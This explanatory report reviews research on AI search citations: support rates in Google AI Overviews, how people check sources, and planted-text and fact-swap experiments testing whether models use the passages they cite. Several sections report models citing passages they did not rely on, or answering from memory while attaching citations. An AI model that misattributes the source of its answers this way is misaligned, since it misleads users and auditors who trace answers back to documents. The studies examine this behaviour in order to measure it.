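For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April. They broke the resulting summaries into 98,020 small claims, compared each with the pages the summary cited, and counted 11.0% as unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the other 7.0%.

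For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September. They estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could score. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

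Differences in the questions probably explain some of the gap. Agnoli and colleagues used long, realistic medical questions, averaging 44 words, while Xu and colleagues used trending queries on topics from sport to shopping. The two teams also divided the text and judged support differently. Neither figure is a general error rate for AI Overviews, and a reviewer checking a medical answer should give more weight to the worse figure.

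Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the text. An overview could give sound medical advice that its citations didn't support, or accurately repeat a poor source. This may be because the model draws on what it learned in training or on pages it doesn't cite, but establishing whether it used a particular source requires an experiment.

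In the health study, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation to check. The share of overviews that cited no sources at all was 6.4% for low-risk questions and 17.6% for high-risk ones, where a bad answer could do more harm. The risk levels are the paper's own grouping of question types, and the high-risk group includes questions about possible emergencies.

### Precision and recall

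Researchers use separate measures for bad citations and missing ones. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support.

Suppose an answer makes ten factual statements. Seven have one citation each and three have none. A checker opens the seven sources and finds that five support their statements. Precision is five out of seven, or about 71%, and recall is five out of ten, or 50%. If the developer deletes the two bad citations, precision rises to 100%, but recall stays at 50% because the answer still contains all five unsupported statements.

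*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applied these measures to four early AI search engines, with people judging the citations. Average precision was 74.5%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, but its recall was only 58.7%. NeevaAI had lower precision, at 72.0%, but higher recall, at 67.6%. A user who spot-checked citations would have preferred Bing Chat, although a larger share of NeevaAI's statements had full support.

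The 56.7% in the health study leaves out statements without citations, so it doesn't quite match either measure. If uncited factual claims count as failures, the supported share falls to roughly 40%, excluding statements the team couldn't score. Neither figure shows whether AI search has improved since 2023, because the questions, units and judges have all changed. The same problem affects a 2025 result that Xu and colleagues mention, in which sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of what several models with web access wrote.

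### How automated judges work and err

People can check the sources for a few thousand statements, but the 2026 studies cover far more, so they rely mostly on software. A typical program splits an answer into statements, pairs each with its citations and downloads the cited pages. It then uses a model to assess whether the text of each page supports the statement, though any of these steps can go wrong.

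The pairing step relies on a guess about which sentences a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues' program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often cite that way, but if the source supports only the last sentence, the earlier ones will probably fail the check, and the program will report missing citations as bad ones.

Downloading cited pages is unreliable because pages change, disappear or sit behind paywalls. The 7.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues found unaddressed could include some that were supported by text they failed to retrieve. Agnoli and colleagues accounted for this by recording a result as indeterminate when the readable pages didn't support the statement and at least one cited page was unavailable.

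The verdicts are often too strict. Agnoli and colleagues coded 100 statements by hand and compared the results with those of HallOumi, the open-source classifier they used. The results matched for 81 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the human coders saw support that HallOumi had missed, perhaps because a page made the point in different words. The 56.7% figure is already corrected for such errors, but the correction is based on a sample of only 100, so the true figure could well be several points higher or lower.

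Onweller and colleagues reviewed between 50 and 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it. The judge marked uncertain claims as failures, which lowers scores. They also warn that a model acting as judge may give higher scores to text like its own, which would distort comparisons between companies. These weaknesses make small differences between models hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to account for the whole problem, since more than 40% of cited health statements still lacked support after the correction.

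### What a guaranteed pointer guarantees

Anthropic's Citations feature, introduced in 2025, prevents false quotations by having software, not the model, copy the cited passage from the supplied document. According to Onweller and colleagues, the reference is exact to the character.

This guarantees that the quoted words appear in the supplied document at the stated location. Software can't copy a sentence from *Fox v. Vice* that isn't in the opinion, so a lawyer who relied only on passages attached this way would have avoided the fabricated quotations in *Fletcher*. The guarantee doesn't cover the model's own prose, which can still contain fabricated quotations.

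It also doesn't ensure that the passage supports the claim. A model could still write that the court in *Lewis* reversed the penalty and point to a real sentence in which the court only discusses it. The model could also make a claim without pointing to any passage, or point to one that had no effect on what it wrote.

The guarantee doesn't cover the documents themselves. If someone uploaded the fake opinions from *Mata*, the software would return exact quotations from them with exact locations. An organisation using such a system has to establish where each document came from before loading it. It also has to keep the version it loaded, because a later reviewer can't use a character position in a file that has since changed.

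## The PaperTrail study: do people check the sources they are given?

The judges in *Fletcher* found the false quotations by opening the cases, but most people who read AI answers seldom open the sources. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested 26 scientists and engineers at NASA to see whether a more detailed display of evidence would change what readers do. The display lowered participants' trust in the model, but they edited its text about as much as they did with simpler citations.

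### What PaperTrail shows the reader

PaperTrail answers questions about a set of research papers. Before anyone asks a question, a model breaks each paper into short claims and software finds the passages that support them. When the system answers a question, it also breaks the answer into claims and compares them with the claims from the papers. Teal cards show the papers' claims that match the answer, and red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out.

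In the comparison interface, readers clicked a highlighted sentence in the answer to see the matching passage from the paper. This feature was meant to represent the citations in commercial products, although many of those link only to a whole page.

The red cards can help where opening a citation can't. In the bridge case, a planner who opened the 2019 survey would have found 60 tonnes there and approved the lorry anyway. A red card giving the 40-tonne limit might have stopped them, provided the newer survey was in the collection as readable text and the software had picked out the claim. In the researchers' tests on two existing datasets, the extraction step recovered 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other.

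Like Google Cloud's grounding service, PaperTrail matches sources to a finished answer, so a teal card doesn't show that the model used the paper.

### The experiment

Each participant used both interfaces, and the researchers compared each person's two results (a within-subjects design). Everyone did the same two tasks in the same order, but the researchers varied which interface came first. In the first task, participants edited an AI draft of about 300 words that compared four papers on Mars exploration. In the second, they treated one of the papers as their own and edited an AI draft defending it against a critical reviewer. They could ask the model questions about the papers, and the researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task.

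After each task, participants rated their trust in the model, their confidence in the edited text and the usability of the interface. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

The count left out common words such as "the". A score of 1 meant that the participant had left the draft essentially alone.

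| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the falls in trust and usability are significant. The paper calls the difference in clicks "marginally significant", which overstates the evidence, since its p-value is 0.137.

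The fall in trust is hard to interpret. The same model answered questions in both conditions, so the answers probably hadn't got worse. Participants may have noticed errors that the ordinary citations didn't reveal, as the researchers hoped. But people who found an interface less usable also tended to trust the model less, so some of the fall may be due to irritation with a clumsy tool.

### Why they didn't edit more

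More than half the participants mentioned time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The system took about 90 seconds on average to answer a question that wasn't from a prepared list, and one participant called it "excruciatingly slow". The interface was also crowded, and on a laptop some windows showed only a line or two of text at a time.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the interface distracted participants from the writing. They also point out that people fall back on quick judgments when checking is hard work, and that participants never learned whether their edits had made the text more accurate. Some may have left the draft alone because they expected PaperTrail to flag any serious problems.

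The reliance score may be part of the explanation too. Suppose 180 words of a draft count towards the score, and a participant spends the whole session checking claims but corrects only one wrong crew size. Their reliance is 1 − 1/180, or 0.994, almost the same as that of somebody who never looked at a source. A participant who rewrites a paragraph for style gets a much lower score. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the edits, so PaperTrail could have helped people correct important errors without the score showing it.

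The sample also limits the result. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants, including some who rushed through without using the interface and some who said delays kept them from engaging with it. That is reasonable in a test of an interface, but it removes people who checked very little, so the remaining 26 may have been more diligent than usual. They all worked for one organisation, and 20 were men. They read unfamiliar papers in a single session. A study this small could also easily miss a moderate change in editing.

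### Trust in citations nobody opens

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and let them ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant links, and others got links that the software picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

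People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with relevant links more than those with random ones. Five citations did not increase trust any more than one did. The software found the relevant links by searching Google for text the chatbot had already written, so even those links played no part in producing the answers.

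Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address. They didn't record whether anyone opened the page. When people looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). People who checked also gave lower ratings in general, but that doesn't prove checking reduces trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it.

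A larger experiment found less sensitivity to bad sources. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines to 4,927 US adults. Invented or broken references raised trust about as much as valid ones. The two results may differ because an invented reference can look right until somebody clicks it, whereas a random address from another person's question often looks wrong at once.

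### How often people look

Three other studies recorded clicks. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues used a month of browsing records from a panel of US adults. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people recruited online answered hard factual questions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong.

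| Study | People | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults | Clicking a source cited in a Google AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people shown citations | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, where engagement was highest |
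| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 308 people recruited online | Clicking a source | 26% of answers |

The rates are higher in studies where people had to answer a question correctly or judge an answer, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that this is why. The 1% figure covers ordinary searches, many of which probably didn't need checking. It may also be slightly low, because Chapekis and colleagues collected the overviews weeks after the searches and matched clicks only to the first three sources.

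People differ widely in how often they check sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, while 45 clicked at least one in all four tasks that offered sources. Self-reported rates of checking are higher. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what a model told them, and only 11% said they never did.

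When the AI was wrong, participants who clicked a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Those who didn't click were right 24.2% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so even this modest advantage may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

Some people question the model instead of opening a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with chatbots. When users replied to a claim or recommendation they could check, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Asking the same system for confirmation is a weak check, as the lawyers in *Mata* discovered, but users often had little else, since only 1.33% of these answers contained a written web address. Software detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities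 in 31.9% of the answers, though that figure is probably too high, because a small check suggested that about a third of the detections were wrong.

### Professionals

There are few figures on how often professionals open sources. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a much simpler design than PaperTrail, in which a clinician clicks a sentence in a patient summary and the original note opens at the closest matching sentence. The 46 participants, who included medical students, rated its usability 86.25 out of 100. This supports the view that PaperTrail's complexity was part of its problem, but the paper doesn't report how often participants clicked or whether they caught errors. One of its authors is also from a company that makes medical summaries.

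Source links may still save professionals time. In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who relied on summaries linked to the records often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy.

Expertise doesn't remove the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. The radiologists didn't need to open a source to check a rating, because the mammogram was already in front of them. Yet when the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

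People with a formal duty to check can also miss errors. *AI Output* (Hom, 2026), a blog post for internal auditors, mentions accounting firms that published nonexistent sources supplied by AI after human reviewers missed them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) discusses *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal in which the opposing lawyers apparently learned of fabricated citations only when the court raised them, even though finding them first would have helped their client.

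### What carries over to a formal review

Unlike a NASA engineer with 20 minutes and an unfamiliar paper, an auditor with a mandate usually has time set aside, can demand records and interview staff, and in an investigation already knows that something went wrong. Professional standards also require more of auditors. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) explains that financial auditors must gather sufficient and appropriate evidence, and that support from independent sources makes it more reliable. A 1% click rate among people searching Google is therefore a poor guide to whether an investigator would open a source.

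The results matter more for everyday oversight. An organisation that lets staff act on AI answers because they can catch mistakes by checking the citations should expect them to leave most citations unopened, particularly when they are busy and the answers are usually right. If the software records which sources a person opened, a later reviewer can better judge how they came to act on an answer, although opening a source doesn't prove they read it.

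Auditors probably face some of the same pressures. *Frontiers in FinTech* also cites research showing that time pressure and large amounts of information limit how well auditors check for consistency. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people used AI agents to help them look for failures in generative AI. They carried out more successful attacks with the agents' help, but often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change.

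### A test with trained auditors

None of these experiments tested whether trained auditors can use citations to find out how an AI produced an answer. Researchers could test this by giving auditors case files with planted faults, so that the researchers know the right finding in each case. Some files might cite a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, and others might omit a newer document. In some, the citation would be correct, but a later search would have added it after the model had answered from memory.

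The set should also include files without faults, so that the test measures false alarms. If eight of 40 files have faults, an auditor who flags all 40 finds every fault but wrongly rejects 32 files. Faults should be rare in at least one version of the test, because auditors may check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

The test should score whether auditors find the fault, identify its cause and recommend the right repair. One group could receive only the answer and its citations, a second could also receive an event log, and a third could receive all of these and rerun the system. The three versions of the bridge case look identical on screen, so the first group would have to guess between them. Researchers should also ask how confident the auditors are, because a confident wrong diagnosis could lead an organisation to repair the wrong part.

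*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logged whether participants followed links or searched the internet independently, how long they took, whether they accepted the model's answer and whether their final answer was right. A test of auditors could start with these measures, but it should also track which records the auditors asked for and whether a second auditor, working from the first one's notes, reaches the same finding.

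A signed statement that a review took place can't replace these measurements. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer's certificate of having reviewed an AI draft shows that the review occurred, but that the review's effectiveness depends on failure rates nobody has measured. Running the auditor test with several time limits would let an organisation estimate how many hours of review it must pay for to catch most of the planted faults.

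## The planted-text experiments: did the model use the source it cites?

To find out whether a model used the page it cites, an auditor has to change the model's input and see what happens to the output. Several research teams have done this, some by copying a few words of a model's answer into an unrelated passage and checking whether the model then cites that passage.

### A definition of citation faithfulness

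Wallat and colleagues supplied the definition that these experiments rely on. Suppose a system retrieves a set of documents A, and the model writes a statement s and cites a document a. The citation is faithful if all of the following hold:

- a belongs to A
- a supports s
- a had a causal effect on s

The causal condition is the hardest to define, and Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract. It doesn't specify how large the document's effect must be, or what to conclude when either the document or the model's memory alone would have produced the statement.

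They therefore describe two signs of a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, as in the altered bridge survey, the model should respond to the change. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Wallat and colleagues built their experiment around irrelevant documents because they thought properly testing the effect of changed information would require a better understanding of how models work inside.

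### The test on Command R+

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real searches that Wikipedia can answer. The test had four steps:

1. The model reads five Wikipedia passages, answers a question and cites passages for particular words in its answer.
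2. The researchers copy some of the cited words, typically about four tokens (words or fragments of words), to the end of a different passage.
3. They ask the same question again with the doctored passage in the model's input.
4. They check whether the model now cites the doctored passage for those words.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, gives an example. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but cited three passages, including the one about Nixon.

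The experiments used three kinds of passage: ones from searches for unrelated questions, ones the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and ones it had cited for a different part of the answer.

| Where the words went | Tests | Same words in the new answer | Doctored passage cited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited passage | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
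| Passage cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates exclude tests in which the second answer no longer contained the copied words, because the researchers then had no matching statement to compare. If those tests count as cases where the model ignored the doctored passage, the rates fall to 9%, 39% and 35%, which still means many citations to passages the model didn't use.

Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is the rate at which Command R+ added a citation in response to a planted phrase, under conditions designed to produce one. It is not an estimate of how many of the model's ordinary citations point to passages it didn't use.

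The test also assumes that the doctored passage doesn't contain the claim. Nixon's speech with an actor's name added at the end still doesn't show who played Apollo Creed. But a relevant passage might describe the character without naming the actor, and adding "Carl Weathers" to that could come close to answering the question. Wallat and colleagues accept that citing a passage that contained the claim might be faithful. Some of the gap between 12% and 57% may therefore come from a reasonable reading of a strange text.

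### Adding a control

Editing a model's input can change its output for reasons unrelated to the edit's content. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control for this when they repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one.

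In one case the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article on Ledger was still in its input.

For each type of passage, they compared how often the model cited it with the planted words and without them:

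attributable rate = share cited with planted words − share cited without planted words

On Natural Questions, the model cited a relevant but previously uncited passage for the planted claim in 52 of 371 cases. Without the planted words, it did so in none of the 371. The rate attributable to the planted words is therefore 14.0 percentage points.

The zero follows from the design. Khan and Bhuyan had selected the passage because the model's original answer didn't cite it for the claim. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and they had set the model to always choose the most probable next word, so it would produce the same answer again, without citing the passage for the claim.

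With random passages, the researchers both swapped in a new passage and planted words in it, so they needed a control to separate the two effects. When the new passage contained no planted words, the four models they eventually tested cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%). Inserting a foreign passage therefore explains almost none of the effect for these models, and it probably does not explain Wallat and colleagues' 12% either.

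The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Suppose an answer has two sentences, one citing passage 1 and the other citing passage 3. A researcher copies words from the first sentence into passage 3, asks the question again and finds a citation to passage 3 somewhere in the new answer. That citation doesn't show that the planted words had an effect, because the model had already cited passage 3 before they were added.

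On Natural Questions, Khan and Bhuyan found a citation to such a passage somewhere in 58 of 69 answers with planted words (84%) and in all 69 without them. By this count, the planting made a citation less likely, and the 84% reflects only how the researchers chose the passages. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, they found 9 of 69 with the words and 0 of 69 without, an attributable rate of 13.0 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues write that they looked for citations attached to the copied statement, so this flaw should affect their 55% less.

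A large difference remains between the studies, 57% against 14.0% for relevant but uncited passages from the same collection of questions. Differences in the models and the scoring are likely reasons. Another is that Command R+ cited about three passages per statement on average and could add one, as it did with Nixon's speech, whereas Qwen had to give up a citation it already had.

### Training on correct answers

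Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this method, software compares each final answer with a known correct one and rewards a match. This teaches a model to search and answer well, and a model that learns to depend on evidence might also learn to cite the passages it uses.

The table gives the attributable rates, in percentage points, for relevant but uncited passages. QAMPARI and HAGRID also draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses passages from the wider web.

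| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The training produced no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, a 3.0-point rise for R-Search on RAGTruth. This makes sense because an agent gets the full reward for a correct answer even if it cites the wrong source.

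But the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. If training had cut the rate on Natural Questions from 14 to 10, Khan and Bhuyan could easily have missed it. They also turned off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in search skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The agents might cite differently when they choose what to read. This setup seems to have suited Search-R1 poorly, since it declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model.

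The rates also depend heavily on the material. The base model was about five times as likely to follow planted words on HAGRID as on RAGTruth, with the same instructions and scoring. To learn how its own system behaves, an organisation would have to test it on its own documents.

### What a moved citation proves

The citation moved from the article on Ledger to the television episode, which showed that four matching words could determine which source the model cited. The model may still have used the article on Ledger when it wrote the original answer.

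Suppose one model learns who played the Joker from the Ledger article, while another already knows. Both then pick a citation by looking for a passage that shares words with their sentence. Planting the words moves the citation in both models, although the original citation was faithful in the first and post-rationalized in the second. The experiment can't distinguish them because it never removes or changes the Ledger article.

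A citation that doesn't change when text is planted doesn't prove that the model used the source either. A model could recall an answer from training, then cite the passage whose meaning best supports it and ignore clumsy planted text every time. It would get a perfect score on the test without using any of its sources.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cited the doctored passage might instead have been following instructions literally. They had told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, and after the planting, the doctored passage did contain the words of the answer. They hadn't checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

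Work on what happens inside a model gives some support to the idea that answering and citing can be separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with simple questions such as the capital of Uganda. They ran each question once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other to see which changed the model's preference for starting a citation.

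The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, in this case Uganda. The model's internal representation of the answer at the point of writing it was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss also recovered more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the components that promote citing, with little effect on whether the answers were correct. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering.

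If that is right, a moved citation is weak evidence about where the answer came from, because it mostly reflects the citing process. It also means that a citation may be faithful by luck, or because the passage a model uses is often the one that shares the most words with its answer. However, the study covers only one small model and short factual questions, and longer answers may work differently.

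### Changing the fact instead

A better way to find out where an answer came from is to change the documents and see whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with six small open models in *Cited but Unused*. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had followed the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory.

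When its passages gave 1967 as the year Apple released the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1967 and cited them, an answer that was obviously wrong but faithful to its source. When the passages gave 1866 for the founding of the Seljuk Empire, the same model wrote the correct date, 1037, but still cited two of the passages.

The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B, Khan and Bhuyan's base model, answered from memory in 35 of 426 cases (8.2%) and attached a citation in all 35. The four larger models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their answers from memory, about the same as for their answers from the passages. The presence of a citation would therefore barely help a reader work out whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

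These rates are sensitive to small details of the method. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the dates in each passage's text but not in its title, so a model could read 2016 in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and 2029 in the text below. When they changed the titles as well, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rate also depended on the size of the change. For that model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. A model that rejects an absurd date shows good judgment, so the smaller change is the fairer test. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the false date but also gave the true one and objected to the source. In one answer it wrote that the date "could be an error in the provided information". More capable models may notice such edits more often, which would make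 this kind of test harder to interpret.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect which answers came from memory, using software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance. They argue that such checks must fail, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary use, where the document and the memory usually match. It doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true date from every passage, so the cited passages no longer agreed with the answers from memory. The software missed the contradiction. Searching the cited passage for the date given in the answer would have identified the answers from memory almost perfectly.

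A deeper difficulty is that the test creates a conflict between the documents and the model's memory that didn't exist in the original run. Abbas and colleagues identified 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages. When the passages gave a false value, the model followed them in 191 of these cases. This shows that the model usually used the documents when they contradicted its memory, but not which of the two produced the original answer when either could have. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes the same problem for documents that overlap with a model's training text, where output looks the same whether it comes from the documents or from memory.

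This gap may not matter much for repairs. If the answer in the bridge case changes when the survey is changed, the county roads department can fix its files with some confidence, even if the model also had the old figure in memory.

The experiments suggest how to run the bridge test properly. The reviewer should replace 60 everywhere it appears in the model's input, including file names, headings and other documents. The new figure should be believable, so 58 is better than 900. Planting "60 tonnes" in a document about repainting the bridge would not help, because a citation that moved there could result from either a mismarked survey or a model answering from memory.

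### Tests of current models

Command R+ dates from 2024, and the models in the later experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, so the rates measured in them can't be applied to the leading systems of late 2026. Within the Qwen family, answers from memory became more common as the models grew, but Abbas and colleagues could not test whether the trend continues. Editing the passages requires only control over what the model reads, but their separate attempt to detect such answers without editing requires the model's probabilities for each word, which closed commercial models don't expose.

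*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) is the closest experiment on a recent commercial model. Selvam and Ghosh had a search agent based on GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions, saved each conversation, changed one thing in the search results and had the model write the final answer again. Each test included two documents supporting the same fact, so the model could reasonably cite either.

Presenting a document with headings and lists, rather than as continuous prose, gave it about half a citation more per answer. In one test about passport rules, a page received no citations as prose and three or four with headings and lists. The model's total number of citations did not rise. Presentation can therefore affect which source gets the credit, but Selvam and Ghosh note that they measured which documents the model cited, not whether it relied on them.

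They also found that 15% of decisions about whether to cite a document changed when they generated the answer again from the same input. This complicates any planted-text test on such a model. Khan and Bhuyan could treat their control as zero because their model always gave the same output for the same input. A reviewer who plants a phrase in GPT-5.4's input, runs it once and sees a citation change can't tell whether the phrase or ordinary variation was responsible. They would have to run the input many times with and without the phrase and compare the citation rates.

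Other tests of current models measure correctness. *CiteVQA* (2026) asked 20 leading models questions about long PDF files and gave credit only when both the answer and the cited location were right. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 76 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but 59 when the citations had to be right too. A model that answers correctly but cites the wrong place has probably read the right place, which again suggests that answering and citing are partly separate. But the score doesn't measure whether a correctly cited passage influenced the answer.

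*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) compares answers with the pages they cite and estimates how much each page contributed. By its measure, ChatGPT drew on each cited page about four times as much as Google or Perplexity did. But a model whose training data included the same facts could write an answer just as similar to the page without using it, and only an intervention could rule that out.

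A model may have some internal basis for reporting where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) tested whether such a report draws on a trace left over from producing the answer or only on a comparison of the finished answer with the model's knowledge. Changing certain stored internal values altered both the report and the source that supplied the answer, which is evidence that a relevant trace exists. The reports could still be inaccurate, and a reviewer without access to the model's internal values couldn't check them this way. A model's written reasoning has similar problems as a record of what produced an answer.

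### Is support enough?

Someone could object that it doesn't matter how the model arrived at a statement if the cited document supports it, because a reader can still verify the statement. Lawyers often remember a rule and then look up a case to cite for it. A mathematical proof is no less valid if its author guessed the theorem first. In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach similarly distinguished how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it, and he assigned only the justification to the theory of knowledge.

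The objection is largely right for a reader with one claim to check. Someone who wants to know when Apple released the iPhone needs a reliable page that gives the date. The version of Qwen that wrote 1967 would not help them, even though it was perfectly faithful to its sources.

It becomes weaker when the reader can't easily judge the source. Wallat and colleagues mention legal and medical documents, where deciding whether a text supports a claim may take expert knowledge. A patient who sees a treatment guideline cited under a piece of advice will probably assume the advice came from the guideline. If the model wrote the advice from memory and the guideline only seems to support it, the patient is unknowingly relying on the model's memory.

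How a model looks for support also affects how strong that support is. A good lawyer who looks up a remembered rule will notice if a later case overturned it, and must tell the court about binding authority that favors the other side. A model that searches only for passages matching its answer will miss the ones that contradict it, so a planner who checked the citation in the bridge case would only become more confident in the wrong figure.

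The objection fails altogether for a reviewer who is diagnosing a system. Suppose the roads department learns that the engineer who conducted the 2019 survey invented some of the measurements, and it wants to find every past answer that relied on the survey. If the citations are faithful, the department can at least start with the answers that cite the survey. If the model chooses citations by matching words, some of those answers came from other sources, and other answers may have used the invented measurements but cited a different file. Checking that each citation supports its statement would not help the department find the answers that relied on the survey.

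### Reasons given afterwards in administrative law

American courts face a version of this problem when they review decisions by government agencies. Since *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court case, courts have had to judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, even if other good reasons would support it.

In that case, managers of a utility company had bought shares while the company was being reorganised under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, saying that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court found that they didn't. The Commission's lawyers then defended the refusal by citing its experience with such companies, but the Court would not uphold it on a ground the Commission hadn't used, and sent the case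 back. The Commission reached the same result, this time relying on its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

The Court required the four-year detour, even though the outcome for the managers was the same both times, because Congress had given the decision to the Commission. Even if a sufficient reason existed, a judge who substituted it for the Commission's own would be guessing at what the Commission would have decided.

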